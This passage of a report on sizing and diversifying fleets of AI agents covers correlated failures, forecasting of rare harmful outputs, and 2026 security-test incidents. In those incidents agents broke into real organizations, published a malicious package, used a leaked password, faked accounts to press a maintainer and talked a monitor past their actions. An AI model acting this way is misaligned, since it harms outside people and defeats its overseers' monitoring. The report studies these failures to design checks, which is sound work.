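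| As k² | Each agent disables a server, which puts more load on the others | 2 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the average for independent failures is the variance of k plus the square of its mean, or about 1 + 1 = 2. With a shared cause, it is 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000.

The shared cause is worse whenever harm grows faster than the number of failures. Real harm often does, though it need not follow a square law. An operator can restore one deleted file from a backup, but a thousand agents deleting files at once may destroy the backups too. A repair team that can handle one break-in a day can't handle a thousand in one day.

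When failures partly share a cause, the operator faces both dangers. If the shared fraction β is 0.1, the chance of at least one harmful failure is still 59%, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all the agents fail together. The average harm in the last row would be about 100. The shared cause adds the risk of a very large accident while barely reducing the risk of small ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test

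Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behavior, rather than only recording whether a single reply did. A prompt that looks safe can still have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior. In most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the model, so they did not have to sample millions of replies.

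If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that one reply to each produces at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so the forecast depends on how bad the worst prompt is likely to be as their number grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by about the same factor. With invented numbers, in which the factor is one half:

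| Number of prompts, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A test that took one reply to each of 1,000 prompts would probably find nothing wrong with this model, but 100,000 prompts would probably include one that draws a harmful reply about a tenth of the time. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

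They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some of the others were so far off that the average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they erred more often on the side of caution. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

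The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt and forecast the highest chance of a misaligned answer. Their forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but an operator can't use it to distinguish a 1% chance of harm from a 10% chance. The method also depends on prompts in use resembling those in the test, and Jones and colleagues checked it only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. An agent's task is harder to forecast than a reply to a fixed prompt, because each action changes the situation in which the agent chooses the next one.

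### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, agents did harm of this kind during security tests. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them.

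One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages, but one of them leaked a password, which the agent used to enter a real company's database. In another incident, an internal research model lost its assigned target when the machine shut down automatically, then broke into neighboring systems.

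In the third incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on one exercise all mistook the same real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the agent downloaded user records and deleted an account. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it then broke into somebody else's machine.

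The three incidents reported in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent and equally risky, a batch of 1,000 would have a 4% chance of at least one such attack. But the risk was probably close to zero for most runs and high for a few, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. All the incidents came from exercises built by one outside company, and four of the six runs made the same mistake about the same victim.

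The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident that month. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. A Mythos 5 agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

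This was much more common than the incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If each run independently had a 21% chance of such an action, the chance of seeing at least one across ten runs would be 90%. eWeek reports unauthorized actions in ten of 122 runs overall, so apparently only one of the other 79 runs included any. The choice of model mattered far more here than the number of agents.

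### What happened when researchers ran the agents again

Replaying an agent from a chosen moment shows whether its action was a fluke. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the AISI agent just before it submitted the malicious code, with a simulated internet. They also inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with the full set of edits. When they asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person.

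Adding a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to a summary stopped most of the attacks, but three of 25 agents still attacked. That 12% failure rate would be fairly good for a single agent, but in a fleet of ten, each with an independent 12% chance of ignoring the warning, there would be a 72% chance that at least one did. An instruction from the user might have worked better.

Reminders also lost much of their effect within a few turns. When Anthropic replayed the PyPI incident and told Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next turn, but only 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between.

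The internal research model had stopped its attack after coming across the name of a real company. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic points out that the long-run danger depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If it has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it has a 94% chance of stopping within 500. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

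These replays suggest that chance mostly determines which agents in a fleet reach the dangerous point. Copies of Mythos 5 that reached it behaved almost identically.

Other models shared the tendency to very different degrees. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran its own simulations and counted any severely harmful action, including earlier steps such as faking an identity:

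| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |

These percentages don't give p for ordinary work, because the scenarios were built to tempt the models and Anthropic's automated tester actively tried to provoke bad behavior. But the newer Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, which may explain part of their improvement. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret.

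### Why the agents did it

Anthropic believes the incidents in its own tests would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the models were reckless in pursuing a task and biased in reasoning about whether the targets were real.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was inside a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of it the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1%. Opus 4.7 noted that the company was real but made the mistake of assuming, without checking, that the exercise allowed the attack.

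Järviniemi and colleagues similarly concluded that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and every kind favored the answer that would let the attack continue. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project, although any human programmer who uses Claude might have one.

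The cause of this bias is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect. Anthropic found no definite root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common as training continued, and extra alignment training reduced the bias.

Every copy of an agent has the habits it learned in training, and an impossible task seems to trigger this one. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems after failing to reach or solve its assigned target. An operator who needs only one success may be tempted to give such a task to a thousand agents at once.

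Anthropic had not seen signs of such severe behavior in its tests before release, because none of them combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the exercise was real. A forecast like that of Jones and colleagues would have had the same gap, since it extrapolates from the situations in the test. OpenAI has since simulated its staff's work with its coding agent, Codex, to forecast misaligned behavior, which should bring the test closer to actual use.

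### More guards, less security

Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, made a related argument about people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He argued that hiring more guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. A new guard might be an insider who helps thieves, guards may become lax when they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

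The insider problem carries over to agents most directly. Like a guard with keys and weapons, an agent may have passwords and permission to change files. If each of N agents has a small independent chance p of misusing them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which grows with N. An agent can do this damage without a hostile motive, by misreading its task or following instructions on a hostile web page. Agents may be worse than guards in one respect, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while other guards may stay loyal if one takes a bribe.

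It is less certain that agents shirk as people do. They don't get bored, and each of Anthropic's incidents involved an agent working alone, so the incidents don't show whether agents take less care when working with others. The excuses that Järviniemi and colleagues collected offer a faint parallel. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer couldn't be an outsider because no responsible organizer would allow an attack on one, treating someone else's presumed caution as a reason to continue. Shirking is a more familiar danger among the people who supervise agents, who may read less carefully when they know that several programs have already approved the work.

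The risk of overcompensation also comes mainly from people. If an operator adds a checker that stops 90% of harmful actions and then gives the fleet ten times as many risky tasks, the average number of harmful failures returns to its original level. Anthropic ran its exercises without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, on the understanding that the exercises had no connection to the internet. It had a good reason, since the safeguards would have prevented the test, but without them a single configuration mistake removed the main remaining protection.

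### Agents that only check

Sagan's argument is weaker against extra agents that can only inspect and reject work. Such a checker can't delete files itself, and if it mistakenly approves a harmful action, the result is no worse than having no checker, as long as the operator hasn't relaxed other precautions.

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 probability of attempting a harmful action. A checker that stops 90% of these actions before they happen reduces the chance of any harm from 63% to 9.5%. A second, equally effective checker whose misses are independent of the first's reduces it to 1%. But if 5% of harmful actions come with an explanation that would convince any checker of this kind, the chance of harm cannot fall below about 5%, however many checkers the operator adds.

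Anthropic's incidents show how that can happen. The company tested a monitor that reads an agent's record afterwards, including its written reasoning. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because the agent's claims about a simulation were persuasive. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though. The same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it was causing.

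Checkers that act in time would have done better. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, mostly because they block almost any exercise in hacking. New monitors built to stop agents escaping their test environments also caught the behavior reliably. A third system, which approves or denies each action in Claude Code, had more mixed results:

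| Agent | Share of its actions that the system would have denied |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

Denying an action doesn't always end the attack. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone after a denial, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and had to be stopped again. The research model's figure may be low because its attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise, which the system had instructions to allow.

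A checker can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. The separate copies of Mythos 5 that judged 79% of the evidence to be real had the same weights as the agent that explained it away, but they hadn't read its plans and earlier conclusions. A fresh copy may therefore catch mistakes that come from an agent's long history, though not those that every copy would make from the start.

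Extra checkers also stop harmless work. If any one of three can veto a task and each wrongly rejects 1% of good ones, the fleet rejects about 30 of every 1,000 good tasks. Moore and Shannon's relays have the same trade-off when wired in series.

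## How should a fleet of agents be sized and varied?

An operator who knows p, the chance that one agent fails, and β, the shared fraction, can size a fleet with a few minutes of arithmetic. Most of the work goes into measuring those two numbers and then lowering them:

1. State the requirement. Decide how many agents must succeed, what will pick out the right result, and how much risk of failure and of harm is acceptable.
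2. Measure p on the kinds of tasks the fleet will meet.
3. Estimate β by giving several agents the same tasks.
4. Add agents until another one barely lowers the risk.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on reducing the causes of failure that the agents share.

### A worked example

Suppose a job needs one correct answer and a perfect checker examines every answer. Each agent fails on 5% of tasks (p = 0.05), and 20% of those failures have causes shared by the whole fleet (β = 0.2). In the beta-factor model, shared causes then make the whole fleet fail on βp, or 1%, of tasks. Each agent also has an independent 4% chance of failing, so a fleet of n agents fails with a probability of about 0.01 + 0.04ⁿ.

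| Agents | Fleet fails, β = 0.2 | Fleet fails, β = 0.1 | Fleet fails, independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.16% | 0.70% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 1.01% | 0.51% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 1 in 10 trillion |

Adding a second agent prevents more than three quarters of the failures, and adding a third prevents very few more. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 halves the floor from 1% to 0.5%. Two agents with a β of 0.1 fail less often than any number of agents with a β of 0.2.

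Whether the third agent is worth its price depends on what a failure costs and on when the agents start. If there is no deadline, the operator can start the second agent only when the checker has rejected the first one's answer, and the third only when it has rejected both. A fleet of up to three then uses an average of 1.06 runs per task instead of three. For an extra agent to pay for itself, a failure has to cost at least this many times as much as one run:

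| Extra agent | All agents start at once | Each starts only if the earlier ones fail |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 26 | 1.3 |
| Third | 650 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 16,000 | 160 |

At $10 a run, a third agent that starts at the same time as the others is worth running only if a failure costs more than about $6,500. If it starts only after the others have failed, that threshold drops to $76.

Waiting also reduces the risk of harm, because fewer agents run. If each run has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of doing serious damage, running three agents on each of 10,000 tasks carries a 26% chance of at least one such accident. Starting them one at a time lowers that to about 10%.

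### Measuring p and β

An agent's failure rate, p, depends on the tasks it is given. If it fails on 2% of small software fixes and 20% of large ones, and one task in six is large, p is 5%. If half the tasks are large, p rises to 11%, although the agent is the same. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) makes the same point about ordinary software, that a test predicts reliability in use only if its mix of cases matches the mix in real use.

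To estimate β, the operator can run three agents on each of 2,000 real tasks. If all three fail on 20 tasks, the joint failure rate is 1%, and dividing that by a p of 0.05 gives a β of 0.2. (Independent failures would account for less than one of the 20.) With only 20 joint failures, the true β could be from about 0.12 to 0.31. An afternoon's test will also miss most outages, so the operator has to add those from the provider's records.

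The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause makes every agent fail, but a hard task may make only most of them fail. Running each task more times removes the need for this assumption. If an agent fails on five of ten runs of a task, the chance that two of those runs, picked at random, both failed is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. For three runs, it is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 8%. Averaging these probabilities over all the tasks gives the failure rate for a fleet of any size up to ten, so the operator can see when adding agents stops reducing it much.

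In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where adding agents stops helping, using votes and debates among three small models. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight. In votes, two agents with different models and different instructions scored 67.7%, while 16 identical agents scored 65.3%.

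Voting probably doesn't explain that last result. If a coin toss settles disagreements between two voters, the pair is right as often as its members are on average. The 65.3% is an average over teams built from each of the three models, so the pair may have had better models or instructions than the typical team.

### Proving that joint failures are rare

Suppose the whole fleet fails on a random task with probability r. The chance of seeing no joint failure in m independent trials is (1 − r)ᵐ. This falls to 5% when mr is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. After m trials without a joint failure, the operator can therefore be 95% confident that r is no more than about

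3 / m

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication still can't rule out a 3% risk of it.

Showing that a fleet's joint failure rate is probably below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. If p is 0.05, 300 such trials show only that β is probably below 0.2, while 30,000 show that it is probably below 0.002. At $10 a run, the longer test would cost at least $300,000, even if the operator starts a second agent only when the first fails. If one joint failure occurs in m trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/m, and the test must be more than 50% longer to reach the same bound.

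The fleet also has to be big enough to pass. Three agents, each with a failure probability p of 0.05, would all fail on about four of the 30,000 tasks even if their failures were independent, so the operator would need at least four agents.

Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 requires 46,000 trials without a failure. The software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England went through such a test. Littlewood and colleagues also advise treating a program as new after every fix, because the fix may have introduced another fault. An operator whose provider replaces the model every few months may never finish testing one version before the next comes out.

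Repeating tasks doesn't reduce the number of different tasks the operator has to test, because repeated runs of one task are not independent draws from the work the fleet will do. If agents complete each of ten tasks 3,000 times, the operator has learned a great deal about those ten but almost nothing about an eleventh that every agent might fail.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured a similar effect in the programs that grade a model's answers during training. A small model answered each of about 25,000 math problems eight times. The grader's mistakes on the eight answers to a problem had a correlation of 0.53, so those answers gave about as much information about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

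Some of that correlation may come from differences in how hard the problems are, which Xin doesn't separate out, but the loss of information is the same either way. An operator who runs 3,750 tasks eight times each has 30,000 results, but the safe value for m is 3,750, which gives a bound of one in 1,250 instead of one in 10,000.

### Agents that work by different methods

Once extra agents stop helping, the operator can try to make the agents less alike or limit what a shared failure can do. Each remedy costs something and leaves some shared causes in place:

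| Remedy | Main cost | Shared cause that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods | Building and maintaining each method | Mistakes in the task description, and tasks that are hard by any method |
| Models with unlike errors | Labelled examples and accounts with several providers | Questions that defeat every model |
| Votes weighted by model family | More influence for weak families | Errors common to several families |
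| A checker from another family | An extra run for each answer, and some good work rejected | Misleading evidence that agent and checker both read |
| Staged release | Delay, even for urgent fixes | Outages, attacks and slow-acting faults |
| Caps on each agent | Some legitimate tasks have to wait for a person | A fault in the cap itself |

The theory behind the first remedy comes from Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that people write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty θ for each task, and the chance that one program from each method fails on the same random task is

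p₁p₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, cov, is positive if tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It is negative if they tend to be easy for the other, and joint failures are then rarer than if the methods failed independently.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of task. One method fails on 8% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and the other method does the reverse, so p is 5% for each method. Two agents that use the same method both fail on 0.34% of tasks. If they use different methods, they both fail on only 0.16%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent.

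Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify counting on a negative covariance in a real project. But they think it is reasonable to expect a mix of equally good methods to do better than a single one. With three such methods and five units, the best split is two, two and one.

Using a second method for one of two agents can raise their joint failure rate if that method is much weaker. If it fails on 10% of the first kind of task and 30% of the second, pairing it with the first method gives a joint failure rate of 0.7%, twice that of two agents using the first method.

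Variety can also make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose three kinds of task each make up 1% of the work. Method A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the third and first. With a perfect checker, a fleet with one agent per method never fails, because at least one method can do each task. If the fleet decides by majority vote, it fails on all three kinds, or 3% of tasks, because two of the three agents fail on each kind. Each method alone fails on only 2%.

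Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether using different methods is worthwhile. Airbus used them for the flight control software of the A320. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the software teams separate would have restricted their contact with the system engineers, and that contact helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Operators of agents face a similar choice, since agents that can't read one another's notes can't correct one another.

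Changing the input is an easier way to add variety. When researchers retried failed cases from Knight and Leveson's experiment with slightly altered inputs, the programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. An operator can do something similar by rewording a task or starting an agent without its earlier notes. Switching programming languages may be too small a change, since AI agents that repeated the experiment made the same circle mistake in all three languages.

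*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more deliberate change. A model turned a plain description of a program into a precise specification that a computer could check, and wrote it in two artificial languages. An algorithm had designed the languages so that the model couldn't carry the structure of one version over to the other. The system accepted a specification only if a separate program proved that the two versions meant the same thing.

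When two specifications written in different languages were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way less often than two written in a single ordinary language. The share fell from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of problems and from 10.1% to 5.7% on a harder set. The reduction was modest, probably because the algorithm built both languages from the same first drafts.

The method used 1.4 times as many tokens as a vote and accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks in the easier set, compared with 73% for the vote. But only 39% of the tasks in that set had a correct specification among the first drafts, so the vote must have accepted many wrong ones. An operator who can send unresolved tasks to a person might prefer the stricter method.

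### Choosing models and weighting their votes

The most accurate models often come from the same company and make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) therefore adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that gives the most new information about the right answer. The paper tests this method on medical exam questions in a true-or-false format, with 12 candidate models.

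The best team had five models and was wrong 16.3% of the time. Picking models by accuracy alone gave an error rate of 17.0%. A rule that mainly avoided overlap did worse, because it brought in models that were right only two thirds of the time. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, was wrong about 16.9% of the time in one of the test runs, so the five-model team improved on it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

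Turkmen and colleagues also calculated how well an unlimited number of equally accurate models could do. They gave each model a hidden score on each question, with a correlation r between any two models' scores, and counted the model as wrong if its score fell below a threshold. Even with the best way of combining the answers, the error can't fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 17% and r is 0.75, about what they found within a model family, the floor is 13.5%. With an r of 0.45, which is typical of models from different families, it is 7.7%. The real teams gained much less than this partly because the models they added were weaker than the first.

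The method needs questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues had more than 8,000 and used 80% of them to estimate how the models' errors overlapped. Larger teams need more questions, because 12 models can give 4,096 different patterns of true and false, and many of those patterns never appear in the sample. This is why their teams got worse beyond a certain size.

Reweighting the votes takes almost no extra resources if the operator already runs many models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. They came from eight families, one of which supplied five of the models. The 17 were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, depending on the test, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

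Giving each family one vote corrected 18% to 26% of the answers to those questions. But Bugaud had selected questions that the ordinary vote got wrong, so no other rule could do worse on them. Over all questions, the score rose slightly on one test and fell on the other two. The largest fall was 0.6 points, on questions about text in images, where the votes of two weak families now counted as much as those of the strong ones.

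Two gentler methods improved all three scores. One reduced the weight of large families without cutting each to a single vote, accounted for each family's accuracy, and gained 0.2 to 0.3 points. The other trained a small program to choose among the candidate answers and gained 0.6 to 2.5 points, but it needed labelled examples. Errors in different families were still correlated at about 0.5, and no weighting of families can remove that correlation.

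Eight models, one from each family, did about as well as all 17 on two of the three tests. This may be the more useful finding for sizing a fleet, because an operator could drop nine models and lose very little on those two tests.

### Checkers that don't share the agent's mistakes

Picking a checker from another model family probably helps more than reweighting votes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured how much more often an answer was right if a checker had accepted it. Checkers from a different family helped most, and models that checked their own answers helped least. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

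Whether the checker shares the agent's misconceptions can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer. If the checker also accepts 10% of wrong answers, 0.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it shares the agent's misconceptions and accepts half of the wrong answers, 2.6% are wrong, well above the 1% floor in the worked example. Starting more agents won't correct these errors, because the operator stops looking once the checker has accepted an answer.

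The strongest models seem to make different mistakes when they check work. According to *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on average on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements.

However, errors with low overlap can still be correlated. If two checkers each made errors on 10% of items independently, both would be wrong on only about 5% of the items that either got wrong. The reported overlap could therefore be well above chance, depending on how often each model was wrong.

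### Staged release and caps

In a staged release, the operator gives a new model, tool or instruction file to a few agents first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its instruction files after its faulty update. By the 3/m rule, the first group has to complete about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one task in 1,000. Ten agents that each do 30 tasks a day would need ten days.

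A fault that appears in every task shows up almost at once if someone is measuring it, but nobody was measuring the flattery in GPT-4o. The first group also can't reveal a fault that begins on a certain date or when an attacker appears. If the new version fixes a security hole, the rest of the fleet stays exposed for those ten days.

Caps limit what an agent can do when it fails, whatever the cause. An operator might limit how much money an agent can spend, which files it can change or how many messages it can send. Littlewood and colleagues describe a precedent in railway signalling, where separate programs monitor the main software and keep its commands within safe limits.

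A spending cap on each agent doesn't by itself prevent a large loss when many agents fail for the same reason. If 1,000 agents can each spend $100, one bad instruction could cost $100,000. A second cap of $2,000 an hour for the whole fleet would limit the loss to $2,000 if someone stops the agents within an hour. It would also block legitimate work on a busy day, so the operator has to set it with normal use in mind.

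Losses of money are easy to cap because they add up. A password needs to leak only once to do harm, so the only effective cap is not to give it to the agent. A cap also has to work when the agents fail, unlike the limit on internet access in Anthropic's security exercises.
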